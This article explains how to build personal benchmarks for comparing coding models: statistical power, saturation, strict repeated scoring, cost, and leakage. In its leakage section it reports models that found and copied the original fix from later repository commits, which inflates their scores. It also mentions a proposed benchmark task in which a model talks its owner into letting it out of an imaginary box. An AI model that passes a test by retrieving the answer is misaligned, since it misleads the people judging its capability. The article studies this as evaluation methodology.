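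Either the two models were equally good at this work, or the work couldn't show which was better. Willison leaned toward the second explanation. He called production coding a less effective way to evaluate a new model than he had expected, and he did not deny that Opus was an improvement.

The weekend's work doesn't show which model is better because the two models worked on different issues. Sonnet got the issues left at the end, in code Opus had already reorganized. The pace also depended on how fast Willison could read and approve changes, and a better model may not speed that up much. A fairer comparison would give both models the same issues from the same starting commit, though both might still finish everything.

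Someone choosing a model for those last issues hardly needs to know which explanation is right. Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus, so it was the better buy if it did the work as well without using many more tokens. But the explanation matters a great deal for a claim about capability, because Willison learned something about Opus 4.5 if the models were equal, and almost nothing about how they compare if the work was too easy.

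### How much one task can reveal

A task helps separate models only if it is uncertain whether they will pass it. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, the variance of its result is *p*(1 − *p*). In the simplest statistical model used for school exams, this variance is also the amount of information one attempt gives about the test-taker's ability.

| Chance of passing | p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum |
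|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 64% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4% |

A task that a model passes 95% of the time therefore gives about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. The table also supports Hamel Husain's suggestion of a 70% pass rate, which still gives most of the information that a 50% rate would.

The exam model rests on an *item response curve*, which shows how the chance of passing one task rises with ability. If *a* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, the simplest version is:

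`P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))`

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. The curve of that chance against ability is steep around that point and flattens at both ends. Suppose one model has an ability of 0 and a better one has an ability of 1, on a scale whose zero is arbitrary.

| Task difficulty | Weaker model passes | Better model passes | Gap | Tasks needed to detect the gap |
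|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 95% | 98% | 3 points | about 570 |
| 0 (medium) | 50% | 73% | 23 points | about 66 |
| 4 (very hard) | 2% | 5% | 3 points | about 570 |

The last column uses Miller's formula, with the same 5% threshold and 80% chance of detection as before, and assumes that one model's luck on a task is unrelated to the other's. The better model is equally far ahead in all three rows, but an engineer with only easy tasks would need hundreds of them to detect the lead.

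Real models can't be ranked so neatly on a single scale. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 image-understanding abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them but behind Qwen-3.8-Max in others, including color perception. A coding task can likewise be easy for one model and hard for another that is better overall. An engineer with twenty tasks and a handful of models can't estimate the curves anyway, but their shape is still a good guide to which tasks to keep.

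### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a model passes 20 tasks out of 20. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *f*)²⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

`f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139`

At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 20 tasks is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. (The Wilson interval gives 16% because it is two-sided.) The limit falls to 8% with 36 tasks and 3% with 100. To show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer would need 299 passes with no failures.

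Two models with perfect scores can fail at quite different rates. A model that fails one task in ten has a 12% chance of passing all 20 tasks in a benchmark, which would give it the same score as a model that almost never fails.

Dozens of models have reached this point on SvelteBench, a public benchmark. According to Svelte Themes' *Svelte Bench*, the benchmark has a model write small components in Svelte, a framework for building web pages, and runs each one against a fixed set of tests. On 3 December 2026, 39 of the 286 models listed had scored 100%. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, was among them, while GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, had scored 98.9%.

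The scores don't show that Gemma writes better Svelte than Astra. Nearly all the scores near the top are multiples of 1/90, so a model would score 98.9% if it failed one run in 90. If two identical models each have a 99% chance of passing each run, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them will get a perfect score in 90 runs. The ranks within the group of 39 mean even less because they follow the alphabetical order of the companies, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in first place to xAI's Grok 4.6 in 39th.

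The one failed run might be due to a flawed test rather than the model. *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench*, a blog post about an earlier set of results, lists nine tests, including one called "inspect" with a warning about "known correctness issues". Sonnet 4.5 passed that test only 40% of the time. If it is still in use, it could easily account for several of the near misses.

A harder test separates some of the same models. Vals AI's *vibe code* requires them to build entire web applications. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 83.52%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol score lower, although each of those three has 100% on SvelteBench. They still have plenty of room to improve at building websites, but SvelteBench can't measure that improvement because it tests small components.

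### How researchers measure saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as *saturated* when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are close but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and a better model may yet pull ahead.

The study, from the EvalEval research coalition, covers 60 text benchmarks and combines the top five scores on each into a single index. In the formulas below, *s*₁ is the best score, *s*₅ is the fifth best and *n* is the number of questions.

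`SE(s) = sqrt(s(1 − s) / √n)`

`R = (s₁ − s₅) / sqrt(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)`

`saturation = exp(−R²)`

*R* compares the spread of the top scores with the spread that chance could produce. If all five scores are the same, *R* is zero and the index is 1. The researchers replace the *n* in the usual standard error with √*n* because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and dividing by *n* would make even trivial gaps look large.

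The index was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of them.

The index would be high for many personal benchmarks too. Suppose the best of five models passes 27 of 36 tasks and the weakest passes 23. The index is 0.84 even though the best model fails a quarter of the tasks, because the formula measures only how close the scores are and treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The owner should read the failed tasks. A better model could still score higher if those tasks are sound, but if they are broken, 27 may be the highest score any model can legitimately get.

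Keeping a benchmark private didn't seem to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 52 public benchmarks and the eight private ones, though eight is too few to rule out a modest benefit. Keeping tasks private makes memorized solutions less likely, but models can still get better at that kind of work.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because a larger *n* in the formula shrinks the standard error and raises *R*. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The share with a high index rose from 43% of those less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but that trend alone wasn't statistically significant.

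If a group of models scores near 100% on sound tasks that cover the intended skill, the models have probably learned it. Whether this holds for a personal benchmark depends on how well its tasks represent the owner's work.

### Why everyday work saturates early

A faithful sample of an engineer's work will probably reach its ceiling early because most of the work is routine, like the Fullscript tasks that every Claude model solved. Building tasks from merged commits makes this more likely, because someone has already solved each problem.

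Suppose 16 of an engineer's 20 tasks are so routine that every current model passes them. Only the other four can distinguish the models. Even if a new model passes all four and the old one fails all four, the paired test still gives a p-value of 0.125. The engineer could replace the routine tasks with harder ones, but the benchmark would then no longer show how well a model handles the engineer's ordinary work.

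It's better to keep both kinds and report them separately, as Fullscript's split between coverage and boundary tasks allows.

If every model passes the routine tasks, the cheapest one may be enough for that work. Knowing this is often more useful to the owner than knowing which model is strongest. Before choosing the cheapest model, the owner should consider how much harm a failure could do, since a model that passes 20 tasks could still fail about one in seven. That failure rate may be acceptable for a script that the owner reads before running, but not for code that deletes the original photographs after copying them.

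When pass rates are close but not identical, the owner can calculate how much the extra successes cost. The project behind the Kotlin programming language publishes a benchmark with the cost and time per task (Kotlin, 2026). Some of its results from 20 November 2026 are below.

| Model and harness | Pass rate | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 75.3% | $0.84 | 9.2 |
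| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 73.7% | $2.64 | 11.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 70.7% | $3.13 | 6.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 70.0% | $0.55 | 6.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 68.0% | $0.22 | 3.8 |

The pass rates differ by at most about seven points, but Astra costs 14 times as much per task as Sonnet. Over 100 tasks, Opus would solve about seven more than Sonnet and cost $62 more, or roughly $8.50 for each extra task solved. If finishing a failed task takes an engineer half an hour, Opus is worth the money, assuming the gap is real. On a benchmark that both models pass completely, Opus would solve no extra tasks, so Sonnet would be the obvious choice.

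### Harder tasks

An engineer who wants to know which model is stronger can replace the easy tasks. An AI agent called Bob had to do this for gptme, an open-source coding assistant. A program was testing changes to the assistant and keeping any that raised its score on three coding tests. *When 100% Means Nothing* (Bob, 2026) reports that the assistant already passed all three, so no change could raise the score. The program ran five times a day and stopped within two minutes each time without finding an improvement.

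Bob wrote three harder tests and aimed for a pass rate of 50% to 80%. One old test required three independent jobs to run at the same time. In the new version, three parts of the program produce items and two parts use them, with a queue between them that holds only three items. If the program sends too few stop signals, it hangs. Another new test requires a list of every error in a set of records, because a hasty solution stops at the first error in each record.

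Claude Haiku 4.5 passed one of the new tests and ran out of time on the other two. Bob called this "exactly right", but a timeout may reflect the time limit more than the model's ability. Bob also expected stronger models to pass two or all three of the tests, which would give some of them perfect scores again.

Harder tasks are less like the owner's normal work, so a model that does better on them may be no better at that work. Scores on the new tasks also aren't comparable with scores on the old ones, so the owner has to run the current model on the new tasks too. It helps to do this soon, because the provider may withdraw that model.

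### A stock of tasks that models still fail

The owner can avoid a sudden rewrite by saving failures as they happen, as Yang does. Willison often gives the same advice, which came from Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. The collection needs steady upkeep, though. Willison once had many tasks that the leading models couldn't do, but by the time Opus 4.5 arrived, models had solved nearly all of them and he hadn't replaced them.

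A new model's first success on such a task can be striking, and Willison would like AI companies to publish prompts that failed on the previous model and work on the new one. But a collection of past failures is biased against the models that failed. An apparent breakthrough can also be luck. If a model has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 saved tasks, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The owner should rerun the task before believing a surprising success.

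A single hard task stops being useful all at once. *New Personal AI benchmarks* describes one person's favorite puzzle, a hard version of a riddle about prisoners and a light bulb. Gemini had solved it after some hesitation, but Claude Fable 5 solved it immediately, and the person couldn't learn anything even from its approach. The puzzle had been on a public web page since 2020, so Fable 5 may also have seen a solution.

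The post suggests replacement tasks that have no fixed answer. In one, the model gets two hours to persuade the benchmark's owner to let it out of an imaginary box. In another, it tutors the owner in an unfamiliar subject, and the owner then takes a test. Models are unlikely to reach the top score on such tasks soon, but testing each model takes hours of the owner's time. The owner also can't learn the same subject from scratch twice, so each new model would need a different subject, which might be easier or harder.

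### Requiring success every time

It takes less work to make old tasks harder by running each one several times and counting it as passed only if the model passes every time. If a model passes each run with probability *p*, it passes *k* runs in a row with probability *p*ᵏ. Over five runs, pass rates of 0.98 and 0.90 become 0.90 and 0.59, so the gap between them grows from 8 points to 31.

Researchers write this strict score as pass^k. They use pass@k for the lenient score, which counts a task if the model passes at least once in *k* runs. With a pass rate of 90%, the lenient score over five runs is 99.999%. The lenient score is relevant to an engineer who can check several attempts and keep the best one, and the strict score to someone who leaves a model to work unattended.

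Google researchers built a benchmark around the strict score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

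The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a family of prompts counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4% and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%, which widened the spread from two points to nearly 12.

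These figures don't show how often the models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the drop might be smaller, or different, for a programmer whose tasks are all text.

A benchmark owner could borrow the variants as well as the repeats. For the photo program, one variant might describe the lost pictures in a user's words. Another might involve two cameras set to the same time instead of one camera on the night the clocks go back. A model that fixes one version and fails another may have matched a familiar pattern without understanding the naming rule. But with three variants for each of 20 tasks, the owner would have to write and check 60 more briefs.

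The strict score widens the gap between two models without strengthening the evidence that they differ. Suppose two models with pass rates of 0.98 and 0.90 do 20 equally difficult tasks five times each. The gap between their average scores is 8 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. The gap between their strict scores is 31 points, but this is also about 2.4 standard errors, because raising the scores to the fifth power magnifies the noise too. Repeating the tasks does strengthen the evidence, since the gap would have been only 1.1 standard errors with one run per task.

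The strict score adds information about how a model's failures are distributed. A model that passes 18 of 20 tasks every time and never passes the other two scores 90% on both measures. A model that fails one run in ten on every task also averages 90%, but its strict score is 59%. The owner can avoid the first model's failures by not giving it those two kinds of work, but can't do the same with the second, which might fail on any task.

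Running everything five times costs five times as much, and a slightly unreliable test distorts the strict score more. If a hidden test rejects correct work 2% of the time, a perfect model will score only about 90%, because it has to pass all five runs. Before using this method, the owner should run the known fix through the tests many times to check that it always passes.

### Scoring cost, time and quality

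Models that all finish a task can still differ in cost and time. The engineer Senko Rašić has each new model build the same small computer games in one attempt and puts the results online for anyone to play. *Vibecode Benchmarks* (Rašić, 2026) lists the cost and time for two generations of Claude Opus, both run in Claude Code at the same effort setting.

| Game | Opus 5, July 2026 | Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
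|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | $21, 40 min | $14, 47 min |
| Block-building world | $19, 50 min | $14, 48 min |
| Flying simulator | $24, 90 min | $11, 46 min |
| Total | $64, 180 min | $39, 141 min |

The newer model cost less on all three games, 39% less in total, and was faster on two. Each result comes from a single run, and Luu's experiments show how misleading the cost of one run can be. Rašić doesn't grade the games, so a visitor has to play them to judge whether the cheaper ones are as good.

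Cost and speed are easy to record and, unlike a pass rate, have no ceiling, so they are especially helpful for breaking ties. GLM-5.3 led the Ed-o-meter by a single task, but its cost is a better reason to choose it. Running all 28 tasks cost $0.28, about a fifth of what GPT-5.5 cost. The one-task lead is weak evidence, because even 28 straight passes are consistent with a failure rate of about 10%. Yau recommends GLM-5.3 to people who want only one model, provided they check with their compliance department, and suggests GPT-5.5 for those who need faster answers. GPT-5.5 began to reply after 13.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 for GLM-5.3.

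Cost is weaker evidence about capability because a company can cut its prices without changing the model. The number of tokens or steps a model uses is a better sign of how efficiently it works, but a model might use fewer because it checks its work less. In Kotlin's benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 took 13 steps per task and Opus 5.5 took 24, yet Opus solved more of the tasks.

Code quality may be the most useful thing to add. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. If the owner of a benchmark that every model passes were equally strict, grading by "Would I merge this?" would lower the pass rate to around 50%, where each task is most informative. Current models may do better than the ones METR tested, however. The drawback is that the owner has to read all the code.

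### When every model fails

A benchmark that no model can pass is also a poor way to compare models. Zero passes in 20 tasks is consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%, so models with quite different success rates can all score zero. The result still suggests that none of them should do this work unsupervised.

Every model may also fail because the task itself is broken, as many of the tasks OpenAI audited were. The owner should therefore check that the original fix still passes and that a capable colleague could have produced it from the brief alone.

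When models from many companies fail the same task, the result is informative if the task is sound. Eight models tried each of the 2,876 questions in *HumanSightBench* three times, and no model answered 461 of them (16%) correctly in any attempt. The researchers argue that shared failures are stronger evidence of a common limitation than mistakes by one model or family, which is reasonable if the answer key is correct. Counting was one of the weakest areas, with accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5%, so the models seem to share a difficulty there.

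Partial credit can separate models that all fail, and so can easier versions of the same task. *Starburst* is a puzzle game that began in summer 2024 as an intelligence test for people. Players see observations of an invented universe and have to work out its laws of physics. Their instruments improve with each level, so each level is easier than the one before. A player's score is the earliest level they solve.

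When the game's creator tested language models on it in late 2024, they failed even at level 13, then the last and easiest. The creator added seven easier levels, the last of which almost anyone could solve. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then solved the game at level 17, and o1 sometimes solved it at level 16. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached level 10, while two of the creator's friends had solved it at levels 6 and 5.

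The levels aren't evenly spaced. From level 10 onward, players get a complete map with every object labeled, but before that they have to piece together sightings of unidentified objects. The creator expected models to be stuck at this step for a year or two, during which they could improve a good deal without any change in their scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro has already reached the ceiling of a shorter version of the game, designed to take two hours.

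The photo developer could build a ladder like this from one old bug. At the easiest level, the brief would explain that the clocks caused the problem and name the file to change. The next level would leave out the file name, and the hardest would include only the user's complaint that some pictures were gone. The starting code and hidden tests would be the same at every level, so the developer would have to write only two more briefs.

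## How a project can favor one model over another

More runs make a score steadier, but they can't correct a benchmark that gives one model an unfair advantage. If the photo developer leaves the old fix in the project's history, a model that looks there will pass every time, no matter how many runs the developer does. A project can also favor the incumbent, the model its owner uses every day, because using that model has shaped so much of the project. And if the owner saves only the tasks that the incumbent failed, the benchmark will favor almost any new model.

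### How answers leak

*Leakage* is any way for a model to get the answer without solving the task. Some models use leaked answers far more than others, so a leak can change which model ranks first. A leak that helped all models equally would only make the tasks easier.

A project can favor a model that learned the fix in training, which may happen if a copy of the code is public. OpenAI first noticed this in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, had hidden tests that required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1.

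OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question three other models over 15 turns per task to see how far the problem went. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that one fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. An engineer can run a simpler version of this test by giving the model the project's name and the first line of the brief, with no files or web access, and asking what the fix changed. If the answer includes details that nobody could guess, the task has leaked and needs replacing, ideally with a commit made after the model's training data ends. A wrong answer is less conclusive, because a model that can't recite a fix might still remember it on seeing the code.

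A model can also look up a public copy during the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing harnesses, prevents this by blocking all network access except the connection to the model.

### Later commits in the repository

Blocking web access doesn't stop a model from finding an answer that is already on the machine. When an engineer moves a project back to an old commit, the files change, but the later commits usually remain in the repository's history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a model that found the original fix with a single search of the history for the bug's issue number. This wasn't malicious, since a sensible developer would do the same. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the later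 fix, noted that the current code lacked it, and copied it along with its comments.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the later commits in a repository affect models' results. They ran models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, first with the repositories as released and then with those commits removed. Some of their results are below.

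| Model | Later commits present | Later commits removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | −0.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

Opus 4.6 scored about three points higher than Opus 4.5 with the leak and about three points lower without it. Qwen3-Coder Next, an open model, appeared to match Opus 4.6 but lost a quarter of its score once the later commits were removed. The researchers ran each model five times on the full benchmark, so the scores in the first column are quite precise, but they still put the models in the wrong order.

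The leak helps models that tend to read a project's history. Gupta and colleagues also told four Qwen models to check each file's history before editing it, while the later commits were still there. Qwen3.6 27B's score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Some of that gain may come from legitimate use of older commits, but the researchers attribute most of it to the leak. The same instruction would be good advice in everyday work, so an owner could easily have it in the project's standing instructions without realizing that it affects the benchmark.

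Removing the link to the online repository isn't enough if later commits remain in the local copy. Zheng and colleagues found this problem in some of their task environments. When they removed those commits too, none of the eight models they tested scored higher, and Opus 4.7's score fell by eight points.

A safer method is to copy only the history leading up to the starting commit. Here, `photos` is the original project and `4f2a91c` is the commit just before the fix.

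```
git -C photos branch start 4f2a91c
git clone --no-local --single-branch --no-tags --branch start photos task
git -C task remote remove origin
```

The first line labels the starting commit, the second copies it and everything before it into a new folder, and the third removes the new folder's link to the original. To check the result, the developer runs `git show` in the new folder with the commit ID of the original fix, which should produce an error. The models must run where they can't reach the original folder.

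Some benchmarks delete the whole history instead, which is simpler but removes old commits that engineers use and that can explain why the code looks as it does. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding model, treats reading earlier commits as legitimate and reading later ones as a leak. The best way to tell them apart in a log is to check whether the commit the model opened is dated before or after the starting commit.

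### Planning documents and prompts

A planning document can also contain the solution, because developers often update a plan to match what they built. The project's instruction file can too. If the photo developer uses today's version, it might include the line "when two photos have the same name, compare their contents", which is most of the fix.

To check whether the material given to a model reveals the solution, a developer can list the names and phrases that first appeared in the fix and search for them in everything the model will see. The developer can also give a model the documents without the code and ask it to describe the solution. If the documents reveal too much, the developer can use each one as it stood at the starting commit or cut the revealing lines. When the task is to carry out a plan, the plan is supposed to contain a design, but every model has to get the same one.

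Finally, a project can favor an AI provider's models if the provider trains them on the engineer's prompts. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company planned to start using data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users to train its models on 24 April 2026, unless they opted out. The data includes what users type, the code they share and what the model returns. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* adds that GitHub can share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. A private benchmark run through Copilot could therefore help future models from GitHub or Microsoft but not those from other companies.

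A brief alone reveals little, but the owner may also be sending the answer. The owner does so whenever a model judge compares a solution with the known fix, and may have done so years earlier by writing the original fix with an AI assistant.

The owner can't inspect a company's training data, so preventing leaks matters more than detecting them. Before the first run, they should check the terms of every service they use, including the judge's, and opt out of training where they can. They can also add a few tasks from recent commits each year. If a new model does much better on the old tasks than on equally difficult new ones, the old ones may have leaked, though with only a handful of tasks this is weak evidence.

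### What secrecy protects against

Keeping a benchmark secret makes it harder for a model to learn the answers in training and for a company to tune a model to the test. It doesn't keep a model from finding answers in later commits or in plans that reveal them, because the owner gives those to the model along with the task.

When an engineer keeps their benchmark tasks secret, nobody else can check the results. Outsiders can look at the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro that OpenAI found to be flawed and decide whether they agree. If an engineer reports that a new model failed eight of 20 secret tasks, readers can't tell whether the model was weak or the tests were broken. This hardly matters to an engineer choosing a model for their own use, but it is a serious weakness if they want to convince other people that one model is more capable.

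An owner can get some of the benefits of both private and public tasks by showing the tasks to a trusted colleague and publishing each one after retiring it. The owner can publish the grading method from the start.

### The pelican on a bicycle

Willison's best-known test is public. Since October 2024 he has asked models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a language model can produce one by writing text. The results often get a lot of attention on Hacker News when a new model comes out, and many people suspect that AI companies train for the test.

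In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argues that a company that trained its model for this task would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would test it with other animals on other vehicles, and a big drop in quality would reveal the training. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who denied that the company works on improving SVG art.

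Castillo's *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (July 2026) turned Willison's idea into a proper experiment. Castillo combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, producing 1,008 pictures. Four of the models came from American companies (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max). Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and how well they fitted together from one to five. The study cost about $80.

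Pelicans came sixth among the eight animals, and bicycles came fifth among the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. But pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, so these low rankings don't rule out that a company trained a model to draw them.

Castillo used a regression to account for how difficult each combination is and how well each company's model draws overall. Castillo then tested each of the seven companies' models for an unexplained advantage on all pelicans, on all bicycles, and on the exact combination of the two, for a total of 21 tests.

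- On pelicans, the companies' differences from the average ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to significant (the smallest p-value was 0.25).
- On bicycles, they ranged from −0.18 for Grok to +0.27 for Gemini. Gemini's p-value was 0.022.
- On the exact combination, GLM-5.2 had the largest advantage, at +0.35, with a p-value of 0.12.

Gemini's bicycle result is the only one below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With 21 tests, chance alone should produce about one such result. A standard correction for running many tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and Gemini's result is above that.

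Castillo also looked for signs that models had memorized a picture. The pelican on a bicycle was the only combination in which all 21 pictures faced right. But 81% of all the bicycle pictures faced right, as did 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters, so this isn't strong evidence of memorization.

The study found no significant evidence that any company had trained for Willison's prompt, but it can't rule out a small effect, because the uncertainty averaged about 0.6 points either way. The regression also compares each company with the average of all seven. If all of them had trained equally hard on pelicans riding bicycles, their shared improvement would have made the combination appear easy. The low ranking of 42nd makes a large shared improvement unlikely, but doesn't exclude it.

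A company that trained its model to draw better SVGs of every kind would also escape detection. Castillo says Google DeepMind openly trains its models this way. The training really does improve the model's drawing, so it isn't cheating, but it can make the drawings a worse guide to the model's other abilities. Willison (2026) called the study excellent and far more diligent than his own occasional checks.

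The quality of the pelican drawings had already stopped matching the models' general quality a few months earlier. On 16 April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026), Willison reports running a compressed 21-gigabyte version of the Qwen model on his laptop. Qwen drew a good bicycle, while Opus got the shape of the frame wrong twice, the second time at its highest thinking setting.

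Willison slightly suspected that Qwen had been specially trained on the pelican test, so he used up one of his secret backup tests, a flamingo on a unicycle. Qwen won that too, partly because he liked a comment in its code about the flamingo's sunglasses. The second win makes special training less likely, but each comparison involved only one or two drawings per model, and Willison knew which model had made each one.

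Willison had noticed that more useful models generally drew better pelicans, but he very much doubted that the small Qwen model was more powerful or useful than Opus 4.7. The test had tracked general quality for about a year and a half and then stopped, with no sign of cheating. A programmer's favorite task could also stop tracking general quality if one company's models happened to improve at exactly that kind of work. The result would still be useful to someone who needed that work done. As Willison points out, anyone who wanted a pelican on a bicycle that day was better off with Qwen.

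### The incumbent's advantages

Even a benchmark with no leaks can favor the model its owner already uses. The owner has probably added to the project's instruction file whenever that model made a mistake, chosen a harness that suits it, and learned how to phrase requests to get good results from it. The model probably also wrote some of the project's code.

The instruction file may matter less than people expect. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three projects, with and without the projects' instruction files. With the files, Claude Code passed 55.6% of its runs, up from 53.3%, and Codex passed 56.9%, down from 58.8%. Most near misses came from poor implementation, not from missing facts about the project. The experiment had only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, so it could easily have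 missed a moderate effect. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents on other tasks and also found no significant effect on success, although the files raised costs.

In *prompt optimization*, researchers try many versions of the instructions and keep the one that works best for a particular model. Experiments with this method come closer than either study to testing a file that someone has spent months adjusting to one model's faults. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) applied it to grammar correction. The small model Qwen3-8B improved from 50.7 to 52.3 with instructions tuned for it, but fell to 23.6 with instructions tuned for Gemini. However, the Gemini instructions slightly improved Claude's score.

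Other results also vary. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that borrowed instructions lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of puzzles with instructions tuned for a weaker model, up from 14.5%. None of these three studies tested coding, but they suggest that another model's instructions usually make a small difference and occasionally severely reduce performance.

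Gupta and colleagues found that the same coding instruction can affect models differently. Telling Claude models to "make 50+ tool calls" encouraged them to check the code instead of theorizing about it, but Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number. An engineer who had added that line to a project to help Claude might well conclude that Gemini was a poor programmer.

Harnesses can favor a model in the same way. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT models tend to edit code with a particular patch format, and that line numbers confused Grok 4.20 even though they help most other models. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GLM 5.1 beat Qwen 3.6-flash by 10 points in the Hermes Agent harness and by 24 points in GenericAgent. Someone who had tried only GenericAgent would have greatly overestimated GLM's lead.

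When Fullscript compared GLM-5 with Opus 4.8, it tested GLM-5 in a harness built for Claude and had an Anthropic model judge the written answers. GLM-5 solved 20 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 26. The team says that some of the gap may come from the harness and the judge, and it didn't correct for either.

There is little evidence that a model works best with its own code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had four models fill in missing parts of a project and then solve a second task that depended on them. The same models did the second task on top of the original human code. In 12 of 16 comparisons, they did worse with their own code, by up to 13.1 points. The clearest warning sign in the code was a subtle change to how it checked inputs or handled errors. The researchers didn't test models on one another's code, so the model that wrote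 a project's existing code could still have an advantage over a newcomer that has to work with it.

The incumbent has a clearer advantage if it wrote the original fix, because the hidden tests may depend on its particular choices. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. A person wrote that fix, but a model that had written it would be more likely than other models to choose that name again.

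Whether an advantage counts as an error depends on what the owner wants to know.

| The incumbent's advantage | When choosing a model | When judging capability | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions written around its habits | Real, but editing may remove it | Error | Also try a short neutral file and one adapted to the newcomer |
| A harness tuned for it | Real if the owner has to keep that harness | Error | Run each model in a harness that suits it |
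| Code it wrote itself | Real for as long as the code remains | Error | Compare tasks from before and after the incumbent arrived |
| An owner who knows how to prompt it | Real, but fades with practice | Error | Use the newcomer for a week or two before deciding |
| Hidden tests that expect its choices | Error | Error | Rewrite the tests to check behavior |

The owner can measure the first two advantages by running the new model twice, once with the current setup and once after an afternoon of adapting the instructions and harness to it. The first score shows what would happen if they switched today. If the second is much higher, the new model may be worth the afternoon of work. Using other tasks to adapt the setup avoids tuning it to the test.

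### Saving only the failures

A project can also favor the new model. Yang finds hard tasks by saving those the current model failed, but this selection biases the comparison against that model.

Suppose two models are equally good, and each has a 70% chance of passing any task on any run. The owner gives the incumbent 100 tasks during ordinary work and saves the 30 it fails. When the newcomer comes out, it passes 21 of those 30. The recorded scores are now 0% for the incumbent and 70% for the newcomer.

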